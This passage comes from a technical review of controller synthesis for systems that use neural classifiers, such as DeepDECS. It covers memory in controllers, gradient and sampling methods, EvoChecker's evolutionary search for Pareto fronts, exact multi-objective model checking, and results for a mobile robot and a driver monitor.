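| Wait if the latest report is an alarm | 9.5% | 22% |
| Wait if either report is an alarm | 0.9% | 40% |
| Wait only if both reports are alarms | 18% | 5% |
| Use the latest report only, waiting more often | 0.9% | 93% |
| Use the latest report only, waiting less often | 80% | 5% |

A controller that remembers the earlier report can reduce dangerous decisions to 0.9 per cent while waiting needlessly in 40 per cent of clear cases. Without memory, it would have to wait in 93 per cent of clear cases to be equally safe. If needless waits must stay at 5 per cent, memory reduces the share of collision courses on which the robot proceeds from 80 to 18 per cent. The benefit depends on the classifier's errors being independent, because remembering the first report would add nothing if the classifier always repeated it.

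A designer can give a DeepDECS controller this kind of memory by adding control settings. The robot might have two settings for "look again", one for after an alarm and one for after a "clear" report. Both would have the same physical effect, but the current setting would record the earlier report, and the controller's next choice may depend on that setting. Junges and colleagues use essentially the same construction when they add memory nodes to a POMDP. The added memory makes the search larger, since the number of parameters can grow with the square of the number of nodes.

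Their experiments show that a small amount of memory can greatly reduce a controller's expected cost. In a loading and unloading benchmark, they found a memoryless controller with an expected cost of at most 82.5, and proved that no memoryless controller could achieve less than 82. With two memory nodes, the expected cost fell to at most 10.6, close to the 10.5 possible with unlimited memory. On a small grid, two nodes reduced the expected cost from at least 5 to at most 4.15, again close to the optimum.

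Adding more memory made good controllers harder to find. Any two-node controller can be written as an eight-node controller that never uses six of its nodes. Yet on the grid, particle swarm optimisation reached a cost of 4.15 in 7.4 seconds with two nodes and did not reach it within 30 minutes with eight.

Jansen and colleagues also describe a satellite that has to avoid other objects in orbit with probability 0.995 by switching between 36 trajectories. Computing a controller without memory took about 20 seconds, and computing one with a memory of size five took five minutes. With memory, the average trajectory was about half as long.

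### Sampling instead of solving

Several methods published in 2026 reduce the computation the search requires by simulating the model or testing a sample of parameter values. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use simulation to propose controllers with memory. Given a history of observations and actions, a planner simulates possible futures and recommends an action. A learning algorithm generalises from these recommendations to a finite-state controller, and Storm checks whether the controller meets the requirement. If the controller does not meet it, the program looks for a history on which the controller and the planner give different actions, and uses that history to correct the controller.

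In one example, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell and has to avoid dangerous cells forever. A controller with four memory nodes moves it right three times and then keeps it moving up and down in a safe area. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot reaches this area with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

A bad recommendation from the planner can waste time but cannot lead to a false guarantee, because Storm checks the finished controller. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a correct controller if the planner's behaviour meets the requirement and needs only finite memory. They also prove that if some controller keeps the system safe with probability above a given threshold, then one with finite memory does too. The problem is still undecidable, since nobody can say in advance how much memory to try before giving up. Their prototype solved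 several problems that are difficult for existing formal tools.

Other methods speed up the search for parameter values. Many searches follow the gradient, which measures how the result changes with small changes in each parameter. Computing the exact gradient requires solving large systems of linear equations at every step. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) instead estimates the gradient from simulated runs.

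The estimate uses the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the derivative of its logarithm. The logarithm of a run's probability is a sum over its steps, so its derivative, called the run's score, is also a sum over steps. When the robot with perfect perception is on a collision course, each wait adds 1/*w*₁ to the score and each decision to proceed subtracts 1/(1 − *w*₁). The program sets the score to 0 if the run fails. The average score over many runs then approaches the derivative of the probability of success with respect to *w*₁. At *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 0, this derivative is about 0.198, so raising *w*₁ by 0.01 increases the probability of success by about 0.2 percentage points.

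In one experiment, gradients estimated from 100,000 simulated runs differed from the exact ones by about 5 per cent. The estimate's speed advantage grew with the size of the chain. For chains with about 260,000 states, computing one exact gradient took over 200 seconds, while the time needed for an estimate depended mainly on the length of the runs. Gall and colleagues also gave each method 100 seconds to optimise artificial chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters. The exact methods completed only a few steps, and the new method achieved much larger improvements.

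Following a gradient can lead to a controller that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The estimate also fails when a probability reaches 0 or 1, because terms such as 1/*w*₁ become infinite. This matters for the robot, whose Pareto-optimal controllers with perfect perception all have *w*₂ = 0. A search could approach that value, and the designer could then set *w*₂ to 0 and check the result exactly.

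*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a complicated formula with a simple polynomial. The method model-checks a random sample of parameter values and fits the polynomial to the results, minimising its largest error λ on the sample. The polynomial is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with a chosen confidence, it is within λ of the true value on all but a small fraction ε of the parameter space. In an example with two parameters and 400 sampled points, λ was 0.04 for probabilities that ranged from about 0.05 to 0.83.

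This is a weak guarantee for a safety requirement, because an optimiser searches for unusual points and the one it selects may lie in the fraction where the polynomial is wrong. Chi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover the optimum unless a further check shows that the error there is small.

They also use DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm that can work with exact values. DIRECT divides the parameter space into rectangles, evaluates the centre of each, and subdivides those that could still contain the best point. If the result never changes by more than *L* per unit of distance, the best value found is within *L* × *d* of the true optimum, where *d* is the largest distance from a centre to a corner. With *w*₂ = 0, for example, the robot's probability of success never rises by more than 0.25 per unit of *w*₁. If DIRECT has divided the range of *w*₁ into 27 equal intervals,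 no point is more than 1/54 from a centre, so the error is below 0.005. For larger models, a reliable value of *L* is often hard to obtain, and estimating it from the slopes between sampled points can give a value that is too low.

With a limit of ten minutes per benchmark, the sampling method, using a constant polynomial, produced results for 1,979 of 2,997 benchmarks. The most successful version of DIRECT produced results for 1,516. Where both finished, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values.

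All three methods optimise one quantity or test one threshold at a time. To find a whole Pareto front with them, a designer would have to repeat the search for many limits on the other objectives. An evolutionary algorithm can look for many trade-offs in a single run.

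## Searching for Pareto-optimal controllers

A model checker evaluates the controllers it is given, so another program has to choose which ones to try. With only a few parameters, this program can try a regular grid of values. With more parameters, it has to be selective. Evolutionary algorithms do this by repeatedly combining and altering the best controllers found so far.

### Grid search

DeepDECS uses grid search for the robot and evolutionary search for the driver monitor. On the grid, each waiting probability ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. PRISM computes the probability of success and the expected time for every combination. The program then discards the controllers whose probability of success is below 0.9, then those that another controller dominates. Fan and Lin search a grid in the same way, but keep only the safest controller with an expected time of at most 15.

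Eleven values per parameter give 11ⁿ combinations for *n* parameters.

| Robot controller | Parameters | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2 | 121 |
| Report and one check | 4 | 14,641 |
| Report and two checks | 8 | 214,358,881 |

If PRISM needed a hundredth of a second per combination, checking all the combinations in the last row would take 25 days. The robot happens to need a smaller search, because one combination of its two check results never occurred in the test set, so two of the eight parameters have no effect. The other six give fewer than 1.8 million combinations.

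A grid can also miss the best values. With one check, the fastest robot that meets the 0.9 minimum has an expected time of 11.29. It waits after every collision report that passed the check and after about 36 per cent of those that failed it. The nearest grid values are 30 per cent, which is not safe enough, and 40 per cent, which increases the expected time to 11.34, a negligible loss. A finer grid would reduce the loss, but halving the step to 0.05 raises the number of combinations for four parameters from 14,641 to 194,481.

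### Why weighted sums miss some trade-offs

Another approach is to combine the objectives into one score, such as expected time plus a penalty for each percentage point of failure, and find the controller with the best score. Repeating this with different penalties gives different trade-offs. But some Pareto-optimal controllers may not have the best score for any penalty.

For example, if we allow only deterministic controllers for the robot with one check and lower the required probability of success to 0.85, five controllers are Pareto-optimal.

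| Waits after | Success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Collision reports that passed the check | 0.869 | 10.84 |
| Collision reports that failed the check | 0.871 | 11.66 |
| All collision reports | 0.972 | 12.32 |
| All collision reports, and "clear" reports that failed | 0.988 | 14.01 |
| All reports | 1 | 29.95 |

Moving from the first controller to the second adds about 3.3 time units per percentage point of success gained, while moving from the second to the third adds less than 0.07. Any weighted sum that ranks the second controller above the first therefore ranks the third above the second, so no weighted sum ever selects the second. On a graph of time against success, the second controller lies above the straight line between its neighbours, in a non-convex part of the front.

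Few designers would mind losing this particular controller, but a weighted sum would also miss a useful compromise that lay only slightly above the line, whatever weights the designer tried. Minimising time for a series of required success probabilities would find such compromises, but it would need a separate search for each probability.

Probabilistic controllers remove the problem for the robot. It can wait after only some of the collision reports that failed the check, which lets it reach every point on the line between the first and third controllers, and some of these points dominate the second. Many design choices do not allow such mixing. For example, a queue's capacity must be a whole number of requests.

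### Templates and genes

EvoChecker searches for the whole front at once. Gerasimou, Tamburrelli and Calinescu (2015), in *Search-Based Synthesis of Probabilistic Models for Quality-of-Service Software Engineering*, introduced it as a tool for designing software, and DeepDECS can use it because a controller's parameters are design choices too. The designer writes a template, which is a PRISM model with the keyword "evolve" in front of everything the search may change. For one of the robot's waiting probabilities, the line would be

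`evolve double x1true [0..1];`

One of the systems used to test EvoChecker is the power manager of a disk drive, which is a discrete-event controller. The drive uses 2.15 watts when busy and 0.13 watts when asleep, and the manager decides when the drive changes state. Its template contains all three constructs that EvoChecker adds to the language.

| Construct | Example from the disk drive | Genes |
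|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The capacity of a request queue, from 3 to 15 | 1 |
| Probability distribution | Start waking the sleeping drive when an urgent request arrives (0.1 to 0.3), or do not (0.7 to 0.9) | 1 per probability |
| Module | Alternative versions of the whole power manager | 1 |

EvoChecker turns the template into a list of genes, each with a permitted range. The gene for a module is the number of the chosen version. A robot controller with one check has four genes, all between 0 and 1.

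### Breeding better controllers

Gerasimou, Calinescu and Tamburrelli (2018), in *Synthesis of Probabilistic Models for Quality-of-Service Software Engineering*, describe the search in more detail. It proceeds as follows.

1. Create a population of random gene lists. They used 100.
2. Put each list of genes into the template and have PRISM compute every constraint and objective.
3. Rank the population, and give the fitter members a better chance of becoming parents.
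4. Produce new lists by crossover, which exchanges genes between two parents, and mutation, which changes some genes at random.
5. Evaluate the new lists, and select the next population from the old and new members together.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the time runs out, the number of evaluations reaches a limit, or the best members have stopped improving for a set number of rounds.

The algorithm outputs the non-dominated members of the final population. Keeping the best old members in step 5 is called elitism. Without it, the search could lose a good controller if its offspring were worse.

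Suppose the robot has four genes, which are its probabilities of waiting after each type of report, in this order: a collision report that passed the check, a collision report that failed it, a "clear" report that failed it, and a "clear" report that passed it. Crossover cuts two parents after the second gene and swaps the remaining genes.

| Controller | Genes | Success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
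| Parent 1 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.914 | 11.48 |
| Parent 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.929 | 13.21 |
| Child 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.903 | 12.62 |
| Child 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.936 | 11.89 |

Child 2 dominates Parent 2 because it no longer waits after "clear" reports. Child 1 has inherited those waits and is worse than Parent 1 on both objectives. The algorithm can rank the children from PRISM's figures alone.

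Crossover can only rearrange values that are already in the population, so mutation is needed to introduce new ones. Gerasimou and colleagues set the mutation probability to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of parameters.

### How the algorithms rank controllers

EvoChecker can use any of several genetic algorithms, which differ mainly in how they choose which members of the population to keep. NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, divides the population into levels. Level 1 contains every member that no other member dominates, level 2 contains those that become non-dominated once level 1 is removed, and so on. Members that violate a constraint come last. In the example, Parent 1 and Child 2 are on level 1, and Parent 2 and Child 1 are on level 2. If the next population had room for only two members, it would consist of Parent 1 and Child 2.

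Often only part of a level fits in the next population, so NSGA-II prefers members with a large crowding distance, which measures the gap between a member's two neighbours in the level. For each objective, it divides this gap by the full range of the level, then adds up the results. It always keeps the members at either end.

Suppose four robot controllers on the same level have success probabilities of 0.904, 0.914, 0.924 and 0.972, and expected times of 11.34, 11.48, 11.63 and 12.32. The second has a crowding distance of about 0.6 and the third about 1.7. If the search has to discard one, it discards the second, since the remaining three still cover the range well.

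SPEA2, the strength Pareto evolutionary algorithm, ranks members more finely than NSGA-II. A member's strength is the number of others it dominates, and its score is the total strength of the members that dominate it, so lower scores are better. Child 2 has strength 2 and Parent 1 has strength 1. Only Child 2 dominates Parent 2, so Parent 2 scores 2. Child 2 and Parent 1 both dominate Child 1, so Child 1 scores 3. NSGA-II puts Parent 2 and Child 1 on the same level. SPEA2 also uses each member's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour to favour less crowded parts of the front.

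MOCell, a cellular genetic algorithm, arranges the population on a grid and lets members breed only with their neighbours. Good genes therefore spread slowly, and different parts of the grid can explore different trade-offs for longer. MOCell stores the non-dominated controllers in a separate archive, uses crowding distance to thin the archive, and returns some of the archived controllers to the population.

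Before EvoChecker, *Multiobjective Optimization in Control with Communication for Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (Sadid, Ricker and Hashtrudi-Zad, 2011) applied NSGA-II to supervisory control with several controllers. In its example, two robots explore a map of nine squares and must not occupy the same target square. Each can tell the other about its moves. Messages add to a communication cost, and forbidding moves that would have been safe adds to a control cost. The search found five trade-offs for the first robot. Its control cost was 37,700 with no messages, 27,450 with a communication cost of 1,000, and still 21,200 when the communication cost rose to 12,800.

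### Measuring the quality of a front

Comparing two search algorithms means comparing the sets of points they find. Three common measures do this using a reference front, ideally the true Pareto front. Suppose both objectives are to be minimised, the reference front consists of (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), and a search has found only (1, 4) and (3, 2).

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
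|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | The area (or volume) that the front dominates, up to a fixed bad point | 8, against 11 for the reference front, with (5, 5) as the bad point |
| Inverted generational distance | The average distance from each reference point to the nearest point found | (0 + 1 + 1.41) / 3 = 0.80 |
| Additive epsilon | The smallest amount that, subtracted from every coordinate of the points found, makes them match or beat every reference point | 1 |

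A higher hypervolume is better, as are a lower epsilon and a lower inverted generational distance. Hypervolume increases with both better values and a wider spread. Epsilon depends only on the worst gap, while inverted generational distance averages over all gaps.

All three depend on the units. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds would make it count a thousand times as much in a distance, so researchers often rescale the objectives first.

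### EvoChecker against random search

In 2018, Gerasimou and colleagues tested EvoChecker on three sizes of the disk-drive system and three of the currency-trading system from the previous section. The objectives were power use, lost requests and queue capacity for the disk drive, and response time, probability of failure and cost for the trading system. The search covered which providers to use for each web service, and whether to choose one at random or try them in sequence until one succeeded.

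They ran each genetic algorithm and random search 30 times on each system, allowing 10,000 evaluations per run. The table gives the mean hypervolumes. The numbers of designs are based on two decimal places for probabilities and other real-valued parameters.

| System | Designs | NSGA-II | SPEA2 | MOCell | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk drive, small | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4455 | 0.4458 | 0.4396 | 0.4022 |
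| Disk drive, medium | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4487 | 0.4499 | 0.4386 | 0.3946 |
| Disk drive, large | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4528 | 0.4549 | 0.4395 | 0.3947 |
| Trading, small | 5 × 10³¹ | 0.611 | 0.628 | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| Trading, medium | 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.606 |
| Trading, large | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ | 0.657 | 0.675 | 0.633 | 0.555 |

All three genetic algorithms beat random search on every system and by every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. On the trading system, their lead in hypervolume was much larger for the medium and large versions than for the small one. A further 900 runs with randomly chosen reliabilities, costs and response times gave similar results.

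The best genetic algorithm depended on the measure. SPEA2 had the highest hypervolume on all six systems, but NSGA-II had the best epsilon on the largest trading system, at 3.9 compared with 5.3 for SPEA2, 4.6 for MOCell and 13.0 for random search. Differences in the probability of failure can't exceed 1, so these epsilon values must come mainly from cost or response time.

Model checking took a manageable amount of time, roughly 70 minutes per run for the largest trading system, at about 0.42 seconds per evaluation. The resulting fronts also showed where using more resources stops being worthwhile. For the disk drive, using more than about 1.7 watts hardly reduced the number of lost requests, while slightly lower power increased it sharply.

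Random search is a weak baseline, however, and the reference front was only an approximation. Nobody can compute the true front for 10⁸⁶ designs, so Gerasimou and colleagues pooled the results of all the runs on each system and used the non-dominated ones as the reference. This is standard practice and works for ranking the algorithms. But if every run missed the same good designs, the reference front would lack them too, and readers could not tell from the scores.

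A smaller experiment in the same article did compare a search with the true optimum. It concerned an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and sensors while it operates. No engineer is present to choose from a Pareto front, so EvoChecker combines the objectives into a weighted sum and returns one configuration. Gerasimou and colleagues switched off three of the vehicle's five sensors, which left about 2.6 billion configurations, few enough to search exhaustively. In the three situations they tried, the average score of EvoChecker's configurations was within 9 per cent of the optimum. This suggests the search gets reasonably close, at least on a small problem with a single objective.

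### What the search guarantees

Every controller returned by an evolutionary search satisfies the constraints in the model, because PRISM has checked each one. However, the controllers are only approximately Pareto-optimal, because the search compares them only with others it has evaluated and may have missed a better one.

For safety, the first claim matters more. If the search missed a controller that succeeds with probability 0.95 in the same time as one at 0.92, the robot would be less safe than it could be, but it would still meet the 0.9 minimum.

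The first claim also depends on the requirements file containing the right bound. In their 2018 article, Gerasimou and colleagues set a minimum reliability of 0.98 for the trading system, yet they describe many returned designs with reliability below 0.95. Their project website gives the minimum as 0.9, which would explain these designs. A designer can guard against such mix-ups by rechecking the chosen controller separately from the search.

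Running the search for longer improves the front but cannot prove that it is complete. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* that strategy sampling can only show what is achievable. Bounding what the unsampled strategies could achieve would require further knowledge of the model. They note that evolutionary algorithms have the same limitation. A designer can still ask for more than Pareto optimality. The related tool RODES, for example, also looks for designs that tolerate small changes in their parameters.

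### Exact fronts when the controller sees everything

When the controller of a Markov decision process sees the full state, algorithms can compute the Pareto front exactly or to any desired precision. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) does this with linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the expected number of times the controller takes each action in each state, rather than the probability of taking it.

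The robot with perfect perception shows why this helps. Let *u*₁ be the expected number of times it waits on a collision course during one leg, and *v*₁ the expected number of times it proceeds on one. Let *u*₂ and *v*₂ be the same numbers for when another agent is nearby but the way is clear. The robot looks once at the start and once after every wait, so the expected number of looks is *N* = 1 + *u*₁ + *u*₂. The model's probabilities then require

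*u*₁ + *v*₁ = 0.2*N* and *u*₂ + *v*₂ = 0.6*N*.

The probability of a collision is *v*₁, and the expected time is 9.95 + 5(*u*₁ + *u*₂) + 2.57*v*₁. The fractions in the earlier formulas are gone, and everything is linear. Once the program has found the best values, the probability of waiting on a collision course is *u*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁).

Etessami and colleagues proved that a program can decide in polynomial time whether a given combination of probabilities is achievable. The number of corners on the exact front can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so they also showed how to compute an approximate front in polynomial time. Every achievable point is at most a factor of 1 + ε better than some point on the approximate front.

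Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replaced the linear program with a series of weighted sums. This works because the set of achievable values is convex when the controller may choose at random. Suppose a robot with perfect perception flips a fair coin before each leg of its journey to choose between never waiting and waiting only on collision courses. Its success probability of 0.9 and expected time of 10.832 lie halfway between those of the two behaviours. These are exactly the values of the fastest acceptable controller found earlier, which waits on five out of nine collision courses. Both controllers meet the requirement equally well, although the coin-flipping robot ignores other agents on half the legs.

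For each weighted sum of the objectives, Forejt and colleagues find the best controller, which gives a point on the front. No controller can lie beyond the line of equal scores through that point. The points therefore bound the front from the inside and the lines bound it from the outside. The program chooses new weights where the gap between the points and the lines is widest, and stops when the gap is small enough everywhere. On their benchmarks, this was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large.

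An evolutionary search has no such outer limit, but it can handle problems that these methods cannot. Gerasimou and colleagues note that the 2012 method needs a finite set of actions, supports at most three objectives, and covers only probabilities of reaching a goal and expected total rewards. EvoChecker can also vary queue sizes or replace whole modules.

The exact methods also assume that the controller may respond differently in any two states. A controller that acts on a classifier's reports cannot do this. For instance, a robot that knows nothing about the other agent's course has to wait equally often in both situations, which adds the equation

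*u*₁/(*u*₁ + *v*₁) = *u*₂/(*u*₂ + *v*₂).

This is not linear, and in larger models such equations can make the set of achievable values non-convex.

Exact methods can still help when perception is imperfect, because no DeepDECS controller can do better than the exact front of the perfect-perception model. The best acceptable robot controller on the grid with one check takes 11.34 time units, compared with 10.83 for perfect perception, so a designer knows that further searching could save at most 0.51. It would actually save only 0.05, because the classifier causes most of the difference.

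### Larger models and other requirements

Exact methods have to store values for every state, which limits the size of the model. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) eases this limit by splitting a Markov decision process into parts. For each part, it stores reusable inner and outer approximations of the trade-offs between the part's exits.

D'Argenio and colleagues avoid storing the states. They represent each strategy by a 32-bit number. When a simulated run reaches a state with several possible actions, the program combines this number with the state, applies a hash function (which turns any input into a seemingly random number), and uses the result to pick an action. The same strategy therefore always picks the same action in the same state, without a stored table of its choices. The program simulates many randomly chosen strategies and draws a front from the cautious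 end of each one's confidence intervals, so that, at a chosen confidence level, every point on the front is achievable. They obtained useful fronts for models too large for the model checker Storm.

This method could also suit controllers that rely on a classifier. D'Argenio and colleagues mention the option of giving the hash function only part of the state. If it received the report and check results but not the true class, the real robot could follow every strategy it produced. However, random sampling doesn't build on good strategies as a genetic algorithm does, and good strategies may be very rare.

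Other recent work broadens the requirements exact methods can handle. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) covers a class of formulas that nest one probability requirement inside another. A designer could use such formulas to limit the risk in every situation the robot reaches, instead of only the average risk at the start. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) optimises convex functions of several total rewards under constraints, so the score need not be a weighted sum.

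When an average is not enough, a designer can compute trade-offs between worst-case totals. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) does this by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. Once the designer has picked a point on the Pareto front, the algorithm subtracts the cost of each move from that point's values and chooses only actions that keep the rest of the run within what remains. This takes time linear in the number of states in the game.

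## Results on a mobile robot and a driver monitor

Calinescu and colleagues tested DeepDECS on two simulated systems, the robot and the driver monitor. For each system they synthesised controllers in four set-ups: with no runtime check, the confidence check, the robustness check, and both checks. They also computed a Pareto front for perfect perception to show how much the classifier's errors worsened the results.

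### The robot

The robot's data came from a two-dimensional simulator in which the robot and the other agent were discs. The other agent started at a random position and heading, with a random speed of up to 2 units per second and a random turning rate. Each example recorded the classifier's five inputs and whether the two discs were on a collision course.

The network has a layer of 40 nodes, a pooling step that takes the largest of every four neighbouring values, a layer of 19 nodes and two outputs. It has about 1,000 trainable parameters, whereas networks that interpret camera images often have millions. The robot experiment therefore tests how DeepDECS handles a classifier's errors, but not whether its runtime checks work on large networks.

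The 0.9 minimum for the robot's probability of success comes from the 2024 paper. In the 2022 version, Calinescu and colleagues set the minimum at only 0.75, which a robot that never waits would meet because it succeeds with probability 0.8.

### The driver monitor

The second system is for cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Its inputs include eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, any other task the driver is doing, and data from the car such as its speed and distance from the adjacent lanes. The examples came from a study of drivers in a simulator. Calinescu and colleagues used 60 per cent of them for training, 15 per cent for calibration and validation, and 25 per cent for testing.

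The controller is deterministic and chooses among the eight combinations of optical, acoustic and haptic alerts.

The model observes the driver every four seconds, or 675 times in a 45-minute trip. Each observation adds to two totals:

- **Risk** increases by 1 if the driver is semi-attentive and by 4 if the driver is inattentive.
- **Nuisance** depends on the active alerts, and is higher for an attentive driver. With all three alerts on, it increases by 20 for an attentive driver and by 6 for any other.

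The designers want to minimise both totals and require an expected risk of at most 100 and an expected nuisance of at most 6,000. The risk limit corresponds to 100 seconds of inattention per trip, or 400 seconds of semi-attention. Keeping all three alerts on for a driver who stayed attentive for the whole trip would cause a nuisance of 13,500, more than twice the limit.

The probabilities that a driver's attention changes depend on which alerts are active and come from earlier data. The 2022 version gives two of them. Without alerts, an attentive driver is still attentive at the next observation with probability 0.99775, so attention lasts about half an hour on average. With all three alerts on, an inattentive driver is still inattentive at the next observation with probability 0.809, so inattention lasts about 21 seconds on average.

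Calinescu and colleagues searched for controllers with EvoChecker, using NSGA-II with a population of 1,000 and limits of 200,000 evaluations and five hours on five processors. They say they used an evolutionary algorithm because the design space was too large to search exhaustively, but it is that large only with two checks.

| Checks | Kinds of observation | Possible controllers |
|---|---|---|
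| None | 3 | 8³ = 512 |
| One | 6 | 8⁶ = 262,144 |
| Two | 12 | 8¹² ≈ 69 billion |
| Two, ignoring the empty group | 9 | 8⁹ ≈ 134 million |

Without checks, there are fewer possible controllers than members of the population. With one check, evaluating every controller would have given the exact Pareto front and taken only about 31 per cent more evaluations than the limit. With two checks, the search could cover at most 0.15 per cent of the controllers, even after the number is reduced because one combination of check results never occurred in the test set.

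### What the checks contributed

The 2022 version gives two quality measures for each front. A lower inverted generational distance (IGD) is better, as is a higher hypervolume.

| Checks | Robot: IGD | Robot: hypervolume | Driver monitor: IGD | Driver monitor: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 9.83 | 300.16 | 831,000 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 10 | 48.35 | 893,000 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 10.01 | 77.85 | 852,000 |
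| Both | 0.11 | 10.03 | 40.78 | 894,000 |

One check improved the Pareto front considerably in both systems, and a second check added little. The robustness check was slightly better for the robot, and the confidence check was clearly better for the driver monitor. The 2024 paper reports the same pattern.

The IGD values for the driver monitor mainly reflect nuisance, because nuisance can reach the thousands while risk stays below 100. A designer who cares more about risk might therefore rank the fronts differently.

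The sizes of the hypervolumes are hard to interpret. Calinescu and colleagues say they measured them up to the worst values on the perfect-perception front. If the driver monitor's controllers on that front meet both limits, no hypervolume can exceed 100 × 6,000 = 600,000, yet all four are above 830,000. Either the reference point was different or the perfect-perception front included controllers that violate the limits. The ranking is still informative if all four calculations used the same reference point.

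The published error rates may explain why the robustness check did better for the robot. The classifier missed 6 per cent of the collision courses that passed this check and 17 per cent of those that failed it. The corresponding rates for the confidence check were 7 and 11 per cent. More importantly, roughly two-thirds of all collision courses produced an alarm that passed the robustness check, compared with 41 per cent for the confidence check. Based on the rounded rates, a robot that waits after every alarm that passes the robustness check, and after no others, is estimated to succeed with probability about 0.91 and take about 11.2 time units. At the same success probability, the best controller takes about 11.4 time units with the confidence check and 11.65 with neither check.

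For the driver monitor, the confidence check produced a better Pareto front than the robustness check, even though the network was less accurate on the inputs that passed it. The network recognised between 49 and 85 per cent of all cases, depending on the class. The rates were between 51 and 86 per cent for inputs that passed the confidence check, and between 72 and 90 per cent for those that passed the robustness check. The better front is possible because a failed check may itself be evidence about the driver's state.

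Part of the improvement may also come from the extra choices that any check gives a deterministic controller. Without a check, the controller has to respond to every "semi-attentive" report with the same alerts. Even with a check that passed or failed at random, it could use one combination of alerts after a pass and another after a failure, which would make new compromises possible. A probabilistic controller would gain nothing from this, because it can already choose at random. Repeating the search with a random check would show how much of the fall in IGD from 300 to 48 comes from better information.

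The small differences between the best fronts may not mean much either. An evolutionary search gives different results on each run, which is why Gerasimou and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times. Calinescu and colleagues give a single value for each set-up, with no measure of how much it varies. The two-check search also had far more controllers to choose from but the same number of evaluations, so it may have missed better ones. We therefore can't tell from the hypervolumes of 893,000 and 894,000 whether the second check is worth having.

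### Trusting every prediction

Calinescu and colleagues compared DeepDECS with a baseline that assumes the network is always right. They synthesised controllers under this assumption, then calculated what those controllers would achieve given the network's actual errors. Predicted and actual outcomes differed considerably in both systems. Only two of the robot controllers on the predicted front met the 0.9 minimum, and none of the driver-monitor controllers met both limits.

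Trusting the network makes the predictions worse, probably because the baseline counts false alarms as real dangers. When another agent is nearby, the robot is on a collision course 25 per cent of the time, but the classifier reports one 39 per cent of the time. A designer who believes every report would build the higher figure into the model. The table shows the effect on controllers that never wait after a "clear" report, calculated from the published counts.

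| Probability of waiting after a collision report | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.685 | 0.800 |
| 0.7 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| 0.9 | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.972 |

The predictions are too pessimistic for controllers that often proceed after an alarm, because many of those alarms are false. A designer relying on them would reject the controller that waits after 70 per cent of alarms, although it meets the 0.9 minimum. The predictions are too optimistic for the most cautious controllers, because the model ignores missed collision courses. The controller that waits after every alarm is predicted to have no collisions, but it has one on nearly 3 per cent of legs. By this calculation, three controllers on the grid's predicted front meet the minimum. The published baseline has two, so it must differ from this calculation in some detail.

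False alarms can also explain the driver monitor's result. Even if the network recognises attentive drivers better than any other class, it misreads them as one of the other two classes 10 per cent of the time and as the other 5 per cent of the time. If every report is taken as true, a driver who is attentive throughout adds at least 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.3 to the predicted risk at each observation. That comes to about 200 over the whole trip, so no choice of alerts could bring the predicted risk below the limit of 100.

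The comparison shows that a designer has to model the classifier's errors, but it doesn't show that the runtime checks are necessary. DeepDECS without checks corrects the baseline's mistake using only an ordinary confusion matrix. The baseline is also easy to beat, since an engineer who knew that the classifier was wrong in 22 per cent of clear cases would be unlikely to treat every alarm as real. A classifier whose threshold for reporting a collision course had been tuned to the robot's requirements would be a stronger baseline.

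### Computing costs

Synthesis took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop for each of the robot's set-ups and five hours on the cluster for the driver monitor. A designer has to repeat it only when the model, the requirements or the classifier's error rates change.

The system must perform the runtime checks on every prediction while it operates. On a laptop, their average time ranged from 0.2 milliseconds for the confidence check alone to 110.2 milliseconds for both checks on the driver monitor. The longer time is under 3 per cent of the four seconds between observations. Calinescu and colleagues also compare it with the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation on such cars allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable.

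For faster systems, 110 milliseconds could be too long. In that time, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers more than three metres, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second would take three more pictures. Meeting a safety-critical deadline also depends on the longest time a check can take, not the average.

### Gaps in the published account

The time reported for the robot's grid search is surprisingly short. Calinescu and colleagues state that PRISM analysed every combination of parameter values. Analysing the 214 million combinations for two checks within an hour would require a rate of almost 60,000 a second. Without the empty group, 1.8 million combinations remain, and the rate would be roughly 500 a second. This is more plausible for such a small model, especially if PRISM derived a formula once and then only inserted values. Calinescu and colleagues do not explain which method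 they used.

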